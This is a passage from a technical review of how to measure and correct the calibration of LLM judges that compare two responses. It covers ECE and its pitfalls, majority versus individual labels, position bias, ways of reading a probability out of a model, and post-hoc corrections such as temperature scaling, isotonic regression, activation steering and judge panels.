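The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.086. The judge looks overconfident, since its lowest probabilities are too low and its highest are too high. But 100 votes are weak evidence for this. Even if every stated probability were correct, the ECE would be about 0.07 on average by chance, because 20 votes rarely split in exactly the expected proportion.

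Binning can also hide errors. Suppose half the pairs in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8 receive 0.65 and people prefer B in 80 per cent of them, while the other half receive 0.75 and people prefer B in 60 per cent. The average prediction and the average preference for B are both 0.70, so the bin contributes nothing to the ECE, even though both halves are off by 0.15. Splitting the bin at 0.7 would expose the error, but smaller bins are noisier. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) cites earlier work showing that binning tends to make ECE too low, so it also reports Brier scores. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an introduction to the subject, describes some of the many proposed fixes, such as squaring the gaps, treating each class separately or replacing ECE with a statistical test.

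A popular variant of ECE bins predictions by confidence, the probability the model gives to its preferred answer, and compares confidence with accuracy. With two responses, confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. This variant can miss a consistent bias towards one position. Suppose a judge gives B a probability of 0.7 on pairs whose target is 0.8, and 0.3 on an equal number of pairs whose target is 0.4. It understates B by 0.1 every time. Its confidence is always 0.7, and its verdicts agree with a randomly chosen person 80 per cent of the time on the first kind of pair and 60 per cent on the second, an average of 70 per cent. The confidence variant therefore gives an ECE of zero, whereas binning by the probability of B gives 0.1.

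Li and colleagues' formula appears to be this variant, because it compares accuracy with average confidence. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins. Confidence in the preferred response can't fall below 0.5, so at most six of the bins can contain anything.

A good match to the human distribution doesn't guarantee the best ECE either. Lyu and colleagues adjust a judge's internal activations, without changing its weights, to bring its verdict-token probabilities closer to human ratings. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, their method came closer to the human distributions than any other fixed-weight method on 13 of 14 benchmarks. But in a single-run comparison, it had a worse ECE than a classifier trained to predict one aggregated label per item on 8 of 11 benchmarks.

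### The majority-label problem

In the examples so far, the outcome *Y* has been one random person's vote. Many evaluations use the majority label instead, and this can make a perfect judge look badly calibrated. Take a large test set in which every pair splits 70 to 30 in favour of B, so that the majority label is always "B":

| Judge reports | ECE, majority labels | Brier, majority labels | ECE, individual votes | Brier, individual votes |
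|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both measures favour the judge that reports the true split when they are computed on individual votes. If the evaluator uses majority labels instead, they favour the judge that reports 1.0, even though 30 per cent of the population disagrees with the majority. The Brier score has this problem too, because a judge gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability of whichever outcome the evaluator uses as the label.

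Majority labels are the right standard if a developer wants the probability that most people prefer B. A judge that recognises that 70% of people prefer B should then answer with a number close to 1. If the developer instead asks what share of people prefer B, the correct answer is 0.7, and it is a mistake to grade that answer as the probability that B wins the majority.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) raised this objection and demonstrated it on ChaosNLI, the inference dataset with 100 votes per example. The paper evaluated an "oracle" that outputs the human vote shares themselves. The oracle's top label always agrees with the majority, but its average confidence is well below 1, so its ECE was 0.25. RoBERTa, an older language model fine-tuned for the task, had an ECE of 0.14. Temperature scaling, which softens or sharpens all of a model's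 probabilities with one fitted constant, reduced this to 0.03. By this measure, the human distribution was the least well calibrated of the three. The effect was this large partly because the dataset's creators selected examples on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed.

Baan and colleagues propose to compare the model with the human distribution on each item instead. Their entropy error (EntCE) compares how evenly the two distributions spread their probability. A ranking score (RankCS) counts the items on which the model puts the labels in the same order as people do. The strictest measure, DistCE, is the total variation distance between the distributions, which for two responses is simply the absolute difference between *p* and the vote share. On a 70–30 pair they give:

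| Judge reports | EntCE | Same order? | DistCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | No | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | +0.06 | Yes | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | −0.61 | Yes | 0.3 |

For a choice between two responses, the ranking score only measures whether the judge agrees with the majority. The entropy error is the same whether the judge gives a response a probability of 0.3 or 0.7, since a 30–70 split is as even as a 70–30 one. DistCE is the only one of these measures that is zero exactly when the judge's probability equals the vote share.

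It also makes temperature scaling look less effective. Scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE by four fifths, but its average DistCE only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. Fewer examples had very large errors after scaling, but fewer were almost exactly right. For comparison, the researchers built two artificial classifiers, each from a sample of 20 of the 100 votes on every example. Both had much smaller errors than RoBERTa did before or after scaling. The comparison slightly favours the artificial classifiers, because their 20 votes are among the 100 used to score them.

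DistCE needs many votes per item. If single votes stand in for the human distribution, reporting the true probability doesn't always give the best expected score, so DistCE isn't a proper scoring rule in that case, although Baan and colleagues call it one. On a 70–30 pair, the expected absolute difference between *p* and one vote is 0.7 − 0.4*p*, which is 0.42 for an honest report of 0.7 and 0.30 for a report of 1.0. Absolute error therefore rewards the same overconfidence as majority labels do, while expected squared error is lowest at 0.7.

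Later work has mostly accepted the objection while keeping ECE. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, compute it twice, once against majority labels and once against labels that they draw at random from the annotators' distribution, averaging over 100 draws. Their simplest demonstration uses artificial points in three clusters. Two clusters have an undisputed label, and the points in the middle one have a 70 per cent chance of one label and a 30 per cent chance of another. The researchers trained a small network on majority labels and then fitted standard corrections to majority labels as well:

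| Correction | ECE, majority labels | ECE, sampled labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

Every correction improved the figure a conventional evaluation would report and made the other figure worse. Temperature scaling did this by sharpening the network's probabilities, which brought them closer to the unanimous labels it was fitting.

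On real data, the conflict appears less consistently. Dogah fitted one temperature to majority labels and another to human vote shares, then compared them on held-out examples. For DistilBERT, a small language model, on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, the majority-label temperature gave a lower majority-label ECE (0.091 against 0.130) but a higher squared error against the vote shares (0.184 against 0.140). In the other five ChaosNLI tests, the vote-share temperature did better on both measures.

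The models' accuracy probably explains the difference. DistilBERT picked the majority label 75 per cent of the time in the test where the measures disagreed, compared with 50 to 71 per cent in the other tests. A model that often gets the majority wrong needs to be less confident by either standard. As it gets better at picking the majority label, its confidence has to be closer to 1 to be calibrated against that label, whatever the actual split. The distortion should therefore be worst for good judges, and Baan and colleagues' oracle is the extreme case.

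Li and colleagues cite Baan and colleagues' paper, but their own calibration tests follow the older convention. They binarise the votes on each untied pair into a preference label and compute both ECE and the Brier score against these labels. With ten votes, a label doesn't always match the majority of the population, so the report with the best expected Brier score is the probability that B wins a ten-vote sample that isn't tied:

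| Target *p*\* | Report with the best expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | more than 0.999 |

Against binarised labels, a judge that correctly reports 0.7 would have a calibration gap of about 0.25 on pairs with that target. Li and colleagues argue that ECE shrinks as a judge approaches the target distribution. This is true if the outcomes are individual votes. With their binarised labels, however, a judge's ECE increases when it moves from 0.95 to the correct 0.7 on these pairs. Their reinforcement learning uses single votes, so it rewards the judge for reporting 0.7.

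Of their alignment and calibration measures, only the mean squared error against the ten-vote share measures the match to the target. It also ranks judges exactly as a Brier score on the individual votes would. If *y*ⱼ is one of *m* votes and *p̂* is their average, then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(p-y_j)^2 = (p-\hat p)^2 + \hat p\,(1-\hat p),$$

and the last term is the same for every judge. A better ECE would need no new labels either. The researchers could compare the average stated probability in each bin with the average vote share, and keep the tied pairs.

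### Swapping the two responses

A judge's probability shouldn't depend on which response comes first. If it gives B a probability of 0.8 when B is second, it should give A a probability of 0.2 after the responses swap places and A is second. Li and colleagues measure departures from this rule with the symmetry deviation,

$$\Delta = p_{\text{orig}} + p_{\text{swap}} - 1,$$

where both terms are the judge's probability that the second response is better. If a judge reports 0.8 in the original order and 0.5 after the swap, the sum is 1.3 and the deviation is 0.3. A positive deviation means that the judge favours the second position, and a negative one means that it favours the first.

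To get a single estimate for B, one can average the two reports after converting the second to a probability for B. Here that gives (0.8 + (1 − 0.5))/2 = 0.65. Each original report then equals this symmetrised value (or its complement, 0.35) plus half the deviation, 0.15. If *s* is the symmetrised probability of B, the average squared distance from the target over the two orders is

$$\frac{(p_{\text{orig}}-p^*)^2 + (p_{\text{swap}}-(1-p^*))^2}{2} = (s-p^*)^2 + \frac{\Delta^2}{4}.$$

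Averaging the two orders therefore removes Δ²/4 from the error, or 0.0225 in this example, but requires running the judge twice. The formula assumes that the order doesn't affect people's choices. If annotators tend to click on the first response, swapping the responses doesn't simply reverse the human target.

Positive and negative deviations can cancel out over a test set, so Li and colleagues average their absolute values. Calibration does little to prevent this cancellation. If a test set contains every pair in both orders, the average vote is 0.5. A calibrated judge's average report must then also be 0.5, so its average signed deviation is zero. The judge could still deviate by 0.3 in one direction on half the pairs and by 0.3 in the other on the rest.

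Li and colleagues also report consistency, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same winner in both orders. A judge can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Suppose a judge gives the second response 0.95 when B is second and 0.30 when A is second. It picks B both times, so it is consistent despite a deviation of 0.25. If it instead gives the second response 0.55 and 0.52, its choice changes with the order, even though the deviation is only 0.07.

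A judge can also have a low deviation just because its probabilities are close to 0.5. A judge that always reports 0.5 has a deviation of zero. Moving every probability closer to 0.5 shrinks the deviation without changing any verdict. Temperature scaling did this to an untrained Gemma-2-9B, whose average absolute deviation fell from 0.19 to 0.12 while its consistency stayed at 79.63 per cent.

### Calibration within groups

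Suppose a judge gives 0.7 to many pairs, half of them about programming and half about medical advice. People prefer B in 90 per cent of the programming pairs and 50 per cent of the medical ones. The overall frequency is 70 per cent, so the judge appears calibrated, but it is off by 0.2 on both topics. A developer who uses it only for medical questions would be relying on a badly calibrated judge. To rule this out, the calibration condition has to hold within each group *G*:

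$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid p(x)=c,\; x \in G\right] = c.$$

A judge is multicalibrated if it meets this condition for every group in a large collection of possibly overlapping groups. A judge that matches *p*\*(*x*) on every pair meets it for any group that depends only on the prompt and the responses, including groups based on which model wrote a response. Failures on these model-based groups are particularly damaging. If a judge overstates one developer's models by 0.1 and understates another's by the same amount, it can rank the models wrongly even though the errors cancel in the overall figure.

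In Tao and colleagues' artificial data, nearly all of the error that remained after each correction came from the cluster on which annotators disagreed. On their real images and inference examples, the gap between the model's confidence after temperature scaling and the human share for the same label rose steadily with disagreement. On ChaosNLI, the gap ranged from 19 to 25 percentage points. A low average error over mostly uncontroversial pairs can thus hide large errors on contested pairs, where a probabilistic judge is supposed to be useful. Detecting these errors requires repeated votes, since a single vote doesn't show whether a pair is contested.

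Calibration is harder to measure in small groups. If a developer divides 1,000 test pairs equally among ten topics, with ten bins per topic, each bin holds ten pairs. With one vote per pair, chance alone produces gaps of around 0.1 between the average stated probability and the average vote in a bin. Comparing these averages over a whole topic is less noisy, with a standard error of at most 0.05 for 100 pairs, but it misses errors that cancel out within the topic.

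A judge can match the pooled votes of several groups of annotators and still be wrong about each group, because its input includes the prompt but not the annotator's group. In the earlier example of experts and ordinary readers, a judge that matches the equal mixture reports 0.55, which is 0.25 away from the correct probability for either group. More training on the pooled votes would not fix this, since 0.55 is the correct probability for the mixture. To match each group, the judge would have to report a separate probability for each one or receive the group as part of its input.

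Baan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures simplify by using one human distribution per item, which may represent none of the subpopulations within it. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a paper on rating the severity of cyberbullying, treats it as an open question whether models that preserve the overall distribution of labels represent different demographic groups equally well. To answer this question for a judge, researchers need to know who cast each vote. Li and colleagues could test a version of this on their simulated votes by comparing the judge's probabilities with each persona's votes separately. This would show whether the judge's errors fall mainly on the six less heavily weighted personas.

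## How is a probability read out of a model, and how far can it be corrected afterwards?

The tests above take the judge's number as given, but a developer can extract several different numbers from the same model for the same pair. Four read-outs are common:

| Read-out | Formula for *p*(*x*) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | The number the model writes | One run |
| Verdict-token probability | $\dfrac{e^{\ell_B}}{e^{\ell_A}+e^{\ell_B}}$ | One run, with access to token scores |
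| Share of repeated verdicts | $\dfrac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[v_j = B]$ | *n* runs |
| Expected value over number tokens | $\sum_v v\,q(v)$ | One run, with access to token scores |

Here ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the scores the model computes for the tokens "A" and "B", and *v*ⱼ is the verdict in the *j*-th of *n* sampled runs. In the last row, *q*(*v*) is the next-token probability of the number *v*, rescaled so that the probabilities of the permitted numbers add up to 1. Some commercial models return only text, which rules out the second and fourth read-outs for them.

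### How each read-out fails

The scores a judge states tend to be coarse. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5 used only about 20 different values when it could give each response any score from 0 to 100. Statements about uncertainty can also be too confident. When Landesberg asked the judge for 95 per cent confidence intervals around its scores, only 74 per cent contained the reference score.

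The verdict-token probability has a different problem when the model writes reasons first. Let *z* stand for the text of the reasons. The model's overall probability of answering "B" is an average over all the reasons it might write:

$$\Pr(B \mid x) = \sum_z \Pr(z \mid x)\,\Pr(B \mid x, z).$$

A single run produces one chain of thought *z*, and the token scores give only Pr(*B* | *x*, *z*). Suppose seven in ten chains of thought lead to "B" with probability 0.99, and the other three lead to "B" with probability 0.01. The overall probability of "B" is about 0.70, but each run gives either 0.99 or 0.01.

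Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) showed in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* how much a model's verdict distribution narrows when it writes reasons first. They asked models which of two responses was better, with and without reasons, and computed the standard deviation of the verdict on a scale from 0 to 1. On the RewardBench test set, GPT-4o's average standard deviation fell from 0.065 without reasons to 0.002 with them. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.318 to 0.215. So once GPT-4o has written its reasons, its verdict-token probability contains little more information than the verdict alone.

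Repeated sampling estimates the average over *z* but requires *n* runs. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that a model's reasons almost determine its verdict, and therefore counted verdicts and ignored token probabilities. If the model's overall probability of "B" is 0.7, the share of "B" verdicts in 20 runs has a standard deviation of 0.10.

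More runs bring the share closer to the model's own probability of answering "B", which may be far from *p*\*(*x*). A model that answers "B" in every run gives a share of 1, even if 30 per cent of people prefer A. The share also depends on the sampling temperature. Dadkhahi and colleagues sample at 0.5, which would turn a 70–30 choice between two tokens into roughly 84–16.

The expected value uses the model's whole distribution over numbers instead of only the most probable number. Suppose a developer asks for the probability of B in tenths, and the model assigns probability 0.40 to "7", 0.35 to "4" and 0.25 to "5". The most probable answer is 0.7, but the expected value is 0.545. The calculation is easiest when each permitted number is a single token, because a number such as 0.75 would require adding up probabilities over token sequences.

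Wang, Zhang and Choi compared using the mean of a judge's score distribution with using its most probable score, across four models, several kinds of prompt and two test sets. Using the mean was more accurate at picking the labelled winner in 92 of 120 cases. They also measured squared error against averaged human judgements on the chatbot comparisons from Zheng's group, where the judge scored each response on its own, from 1 to 9, without giving reasons. Using the mean reduced the error from 0.145 to 0.097 for GPT-4o and from 0.142 to 0.104 for Llama-3.1-8B.

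Much of this gain comes from breaking ties. On RewardBench, the two responses' most probable scores were equal on 17 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o and 35 per cent for Llama. But a difference between average scores still measures a gap in quality. To compare it with a share of votes, the researchers converted it with their own formula, which divides the average difference by a measure of the scores' spread. The result may not equal the fraction of people who prefer B.

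Written reasons reduced the benefit here too. When the judges scored responses and the researchers took the mean, accuracy was higher without the reasons in 30 of 40 cases. But the smaller models needed reasons when the prompt asked them to name a winner directly. On the chatbot comparisons, removing the reasons cut the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained as a judge, from 75.4 to 33.4 per cent.

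### Stated and token probabilities on the same 490 pairs

Landesberg compared the first two read-outs directly. For each of 490 pairs, one prompt asked for the probability that A was better, and another read-out used the token probabilities of "A" and "B". The table groups the predictions into five ranges and compares them with how often A actually won:

| Range | Stated: average | Stated: A won | Token: average | Token: A won |
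|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The mean error across the five bins was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Most token probabilities lay below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the judge was badly overconfident. In the bin where its average probability for A was 0.98, A won only 61 per cent of the time. Landesberg's averages count every bin equally, whereas an ordinary ECE weights each bin by the number of cases in it. The ECE for token probabilities would probably be above 0.27, because the outer bins hold most of the cases and have large errors.

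Between 0.2 and 0.8, the judge's stated probabilities barely predict the outcome, which the averages don't show. A won 41, 53 and 46 per cent of the time in the three middle bins. If the bins are of similar size, each rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so A may be about as likely to win at a stated probability of 0.3 as at 0.7.

Landesberg's explanation is that a model asked for a single letter is confident in whichever letter it gives, while a model asked for a probability deliberates about uncertainty. The figures fit this explanation but don't test it, because the two prompts also differ in wording and format. The study covers only one judge. It also defines a win as a higher reference score, so the result concerns confidence about the winner and doesn't establish which read-out is closer to the share of people who prefer A.

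### Softening the probabilities and shifting them

Overconfidence of this kind invites a simple correction. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every probability by one fitted number *T*. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, give the equivalent formula for a pairwise probability:

$$\tilde p = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

At *T* = 2, a probability of 0.9 (odds of nine to one) becomes 0.75 (three to one), and 0.1 becomes 0.25. The developer chooses the *T* that minimises the prediction loss on a set of labelled pairs, then applies it to every new pair.

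Changing the temperature never moves a probability of 0.5 and never moves any other probability across 0.5, so a lean towards one position survives. The earlier judge gives the second response 0.8 in one order and 0.5 in the other. At *T* = 2 these become 0.67 and 0.5. The symmetry deviation falls from 0.30 to 0.17, but the two probabilities still sum to more than 1, so the judge still favours whichever response comes second.

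Log-odds make the structure clearer. Write *u* for the judge's preference for B and *b* for its lean towards the second position:

$$\operatorname{logit} p_{\text{orig}} = u + b, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p_{\text{swap}} = -u + b.$$

Temperature scaling divides the preference *u* and the lean *b* by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. Removing the lean requires subtracting *b*. Platt scaling, an older, related method, can do this because it uses labels to fit an added constant as well as a multiplier.

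Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, estimates the constant without labels. The developer replaces the content of the prompt with a meaningless string such as "N/A" and records the model's probabilities. If the judge gives the second response a probability of 0.6 when both responses are "N/A", its bias toward the second response is 1.5 to 1 in odds. If it then gives the second response in a real pair a probability of 0.8, the developer divides the odds of 4 to 1 by 1.5, which gives 2.67 to 1, or a probability of 0.73.

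Batch calibration estimates the lean from real pairs instead. The developer averages the judge's probabilities over a batch of unlabelled comparisons and treats any departure from one half as bias. If the average is 0.6, the correction is the same as before. The method assumes that responses in the two positions are equally good on average. If a developer always puts a new model's response second and people prefer that model's responses, batch calibration removes part of that preference. Including every pair in both orders prevents this.

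Each method subtracts the same constant from every log-odds, so neither repairs general overconfidence. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a more flexible correction for judges whose verdicts change when the positions or the option labels are swapped. It adjusts the observed probabilities towards an unbiased distribution without assuming a particular formula. It uses the order of the model's predictions as a constraint and requires no human labels. The paper reports better results than existing debiasing methods on several benchmarks.

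If the judge has scored a pair in both orders, half the difference between the two log-odds gives *u* directly. In the example of 0.8 and 0.5, this gives B a probability of 0.67, compared with 0.65 from averaging the probabilities. The gap grows when the lean is strong. If *u* and *b* are both 2, the judge's probabilities are 0.98 and 0.5. Averaging them gives B 0.74, while removing *b* gives 0.88.

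Qian and colleagues average the probabilities before they rank responses. Cai and colleagues object that such averages generally don't fit any single set of Bradley–Terry scores. Their method, DIAL, estimates *b* explicitly for each judge. They tested it in simulations and on three benchmarks, for which they collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges in both orders. They report that DIAL still worked when one order was much more common than the other.

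DIAL can estimate a judge's lean towards the first position when each pair appears in only one order. For example, a judge might compare the first of three responses with the second, the second with the third, and the third with the first, always seeing the first-named response first. If scores explain the preferences, the three score differences add up to zero, so the log-odds in favour of the first-named responses add up to three times the lean. But a real cycle of preferences would produce the same pattern, and DIAL would attribute it to position. Data in both orders for the same pair distinguish the two explanations.

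The correction also assumes that each judge has one constant lean. Cai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that sensitivity to order varies with the task and with how close the two responses are. If a judge's lean matters mainly when the two responses are close, a constant correction would be too small for those pairs and too large for others.

### Learning the shape of the correction

Isotonic regression assumes no fixed formula and requires only that a higher score never gets a lower corrected probability. It sorts the labelled pairs by score and records each outcome. Whenever a group has a lower success rate than the neighbouring group with lower scores, it merges the two and assigns them their joint rate.

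Landesberg's bins illustrate this, if one assumes they are equally large. For the stated probabilities, the bins have success rates of 0.12, 0.41, 0.53, 0.46 and 0.76. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so they merge at about 0.50, which gives corrected values of 0.12, 0.41, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.76. For the token probabilities, the three middle bins merge, which gives 0.31, 0.44, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.61.

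Both sets of corrected values are perfectly calibrated on the data used to compute them. The stated probabilities still separate pairs better, because their corrected values range from 0.12 to 0.76, compared with 0.31 to 0.61 for the token probabilities. Correction changes the probability assigned to each score, but it can't separate pairs that received the same score.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, found the same limit when they tested 17 correction methods on four judges' 1-to-5 ratings of single responses across five datasets. Fourteen of the methods significantly reduced the error, yet the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. This is inevitable for methods that never reverse the order of two scores, but the other methods did not change the median either.

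Their preferred method, quantile matching, aligns the overall distribution of the judge's ratings with that of human ratings. If the lowest fifth of the judge's scores ends at 3 and the lowest fifth of human ratings ends at 2, the method changes a judge's score of 3 to 2. This is much weaker than the distribution matching that is the goal for a probabilistic judge, because the overall mix of ratings can be right even when individual responses get the wrong ratings.

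### The limit of any function of one score

Let *s* be the judge's score for a pair, *g*(*s*) any correction, and *m*(*s*) the mean of *p*\* among all pairs with that score. Expanding the squared error around *m*(*s*), as with the Brier score earlier, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(g(s)-p^*)^2 \mid s\right] = (g(s)-m(s))^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p^* \mid s).$$

The correction affects only the first term, and at best it outputs *m*(*s*). The variance of the targets at each score remains.

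Suppose a judge gives 0.8 to two equally common pairs whose targets are 0.9 and 0.5. The best corrected output for both is 0.7, which is calibrated but wrong by 0.2 for each pair. The average squared error falls only from 0.05 to 0.04, so four fifths of the original error remains. Even unlimited labels would not reduce it further, because the correction function must return the same output for both pairs when its input is the same.

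Li and colleagues include temperature-scaled untrained judges among the baselines for their trained ones, and this formula explains what such a baseline can and can't achieve. To go beyond it without retraining, a developer has to give the correction more information than one score. If *t* is an additional input, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p^* \mid s,t)\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p^* \mid s)\right],$$

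with a strict inequality whenever *t* helps to predict the target among pairs with equal scores. If a second judge gives 0.95 and 0.55 to the two pairs above, a function of both judges' scores can output 0.9 and 0.5.

This inequality holds for the best possible function, but a fitted function may use the new input badly. Landesberg corrected the scores of five judges by isotonic regression, which raised their correlation with the reference scores by about 23 per cent on average. Adding response length as an input increased that improvement to 38 per cent, but agreement about which of two responses was better fell by 3.7 percentage points. Length broke ties between equally scored responses, often in the wrong direction.

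### Using the pattern of repeated verdicts

Dadkhahi and colleagues take their additional information from ties. They run the judge *n* times on each pair, half the time in each order, and count verdicts for A, for B and for a tie. Two features summarise the counts:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{n_B+1}{n_A+1}, \qquad t = \ln\frac{n_T+1}{n+1}.$$

The first measures the margin between the responses and the second measures how common ties are. Both quantities enter the three-outcome formula from Zhang and colleagues' model of ties, which makes the probabilities of A, a tie and B proportional to $e^{-\beta s}$, $e^{\eta_0+\gamma t}$ and $e^{\beta s}$. The developer fits β, η₀ and γ to labelled pairs.

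The odds of B against A are ((*n*_B + 1)/(*n*_A + 1))^β, so β works like 1/*T* in temperature scaling. With β = 1, B gets 55 per cent of the non-tie probability from a 5–4 count for B and 91 per cent from a 9–0 count, whereas majority voting would return "B" in both cases.

One reason the researchers modelled ties was to reduce judges' lean towards the translation shown first. They took 336 pairs of translations that people had judged equal and showed each pair to judges in both orders. Without a tie option, Gemini-2.5-Flash chose the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times. With the option, it chose the first 220 times, the second 199 times and a tie 253 times. The paper reports that the lean fell from 14.5 to 3.1 per cent, but the second figure includes ties in its denominator. Excluding ties, it fell to 5 per cent, which is still a large reduction.

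The second reason is that the rate of ties depends heavily on the prompt. Across three slightly different wordings, ties made up 12.4, 21.3 and 37.6 per cent of Gemini's verdicts. A correction fitted under one wording could therefore be wrong under another, and the three parameters would need refitting.

On translation and reward-model benchmarks, the method made smaller errors than majority voting and several other ways of combining verdicts. It matched a consensus of human raters at least as closely as individual raters did. As with GPT-4's agreement figures, this can happen simply because the method predicts the majority well.

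The method's final output is also a label, which can hide the probabilities behind it. Naming the wrong response as the winner counts as an error of 2, and confusing a win with a tie counts as 1. If the model assigns 0.45 to A, 0.10 to a tie and 0.45 to B, naming either response has an expected error of 1.0 and declaring a tie has 0.9. The method therefore outputs "tie" even though the model gave a tie a probability of only 0.10. A developer who wants a probabilistic judge should keep the three probabilities and skip the conversion to a label.

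### Combining many judges

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) gets more information by adding judges, whereas the usual practice is to keep only the most accurate ones. A judge that is reliably wrong is also informative. If the judges err independently, a verdict from a judge with accuracy *a* shifts the log-odds by ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). The shift is 0.85 for an accuracy of 0.7 and −0.85 for 0.3, so the second judge's verdict is equally strong evidence for the opposite answer.

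Real judges share errors, so adding up their verdicts as if they were independent produces extreme probabilities. On the 350 pairs of JudgeBench, the combined probability of 38 judges picked the right response 74 per cent of the time but had a log loss of 1.22, worse than the 0.69 from always answering 0.5. The three most accurate judges did better, with a log loss of 0.50.

The order reversed after beta calibration, a second step that fits a three-parameter curve to the combined probability. On JudgeBench, the log loss was then 0.016 for the full panel and 0.019 for the top five judges. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, it was 0.006 for all 174 judges and 0.013 for the top five. The full panel also did better on two other benchmarks.

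These losses look too low to be right. Simple majority voting, which picked the wrong response on about 30 per cent of JudgeBench pairs, had a mean loss of 0.023 after the same correction. Every pair on which the corrected probability favours the wrong response adds at least ln 2, or 0.69, to the total loss, so a mean of 0.023 allows such errors on at most 3.3 per cent of pairs. A smooth function of the vote fraction seems unlikely to eliminate nine tenths of the errors unless nearly all the pairs had the same label, in which case it could output a number close to 1 regardless of the votes. The argument for keeping weak judges is sound in theory, but these results are doubtful support for it.

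Qian and colleagues weight several judges without human labels. Their method, BT-σ, extends the Bradley–Terry model with one number σₖ for each judge. Judge *k* prefers response *i* to *j* with log-odds (*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)/σₖ, where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the responses' scores. A judge whose probabilities follow the common ranking closely gets a small σₖ and more influence. In tests on text-generation benchmarks, the resulting rankings beat those from plain averaging and from temperature scaling with human labels.

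BT-σ can only establish how confident judges should be relative to one another. Doubling every score and every σₖ leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the data don't determine the overall scale. BT-σ therefore can't detect from the verdicts that every judge is equally overconfident. It also can't detect a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for long answers, and would treat it as part of the common ranking.

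### Steering a judge's activations

A model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each of its layers passes on to the next, hold more information than its final score. The method that Lyu and colleagues call human-residual steering uses them to correct the judge while its weights stay fixed. It has four steps:

1. The judge processes the item as usual, and the program records the activations at one layer and the scores of the rating tokens.
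2. A small linear function converts both into a few coefficients.
3. The coefficients determine a combination of learned directions, which the program adds to the activations at that layer.
4. The remaining layers run on the altered activations and produce new probabilities for each rating.

Training adjusts only the linear function and the directions, by scoring the new probabilities against individual human ratings. The researchers compared the results on 14 benchmarks by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.83 for distributions with no overlap. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the distances were:

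| Method | Average of 14 benchmarks | HelpSteer3 code preferences |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.476 | 0.608 |
| Best correction of the outputs (Dirichlet) | 0.377 | 0.576 |
| Steering | 0.352 | 0.546 |

Dirichlet calibration, which recombines the scores of all the rating tokens, achieved nearly nine tenths of steering's average improvement without using the activations. The judges' outputs therefore contained most of the information needed to correct them, and the activations added a modest amount.

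The last column matters most here because its benchmark asks for a choice between two responses, while most of the others ask for ratings or categories. Every method did much worse on this benchmark, and steering left a larger distance between the judge's distribution and the human one than on any other. Some of that distance is sampling noise from having only a few annotators per pair, which no method can remove. Fine-tuning the model's weights on human distributions brought the judge closer to them than steering did, but trained about 88 times as many parameters.

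### How many human labels the corrections need

| Correction | Human labels required |
|---|---|
| Contextual calibration, batch calibration, CalibraEval, BT-σ | None |
| Temperature scaling | Enough to fit one number |
| Isotonic regression | Enough to estimate a rate for every step |
| Aggregation of repeated verdicts | A small calibration set, to fit three numbers |
| Calibrated panel of judges | At least 30, by its author's estimate |
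| DIAL | None for the position effect; at least one compared pair per preference direction for the human scores |
| Steering | Several ratings per item on the training items, typically 60 per cent of a dataset |

A correction fitted on the minimum number of votes may be imprecise. If a developer estimates a constant bias in log-odds from *n* single votes, the standard error is roughly 1/√(*nv*), where *v* is the average of *p*\*(1 − *p*\*). If *v* is 0.2, 100 votes give a standard error of 0.22, or about 5 percentage points for a probability near 0.5. Isotonic regression would need around 100 votes per step for similar precision, or 1,000 votes for ten steps.

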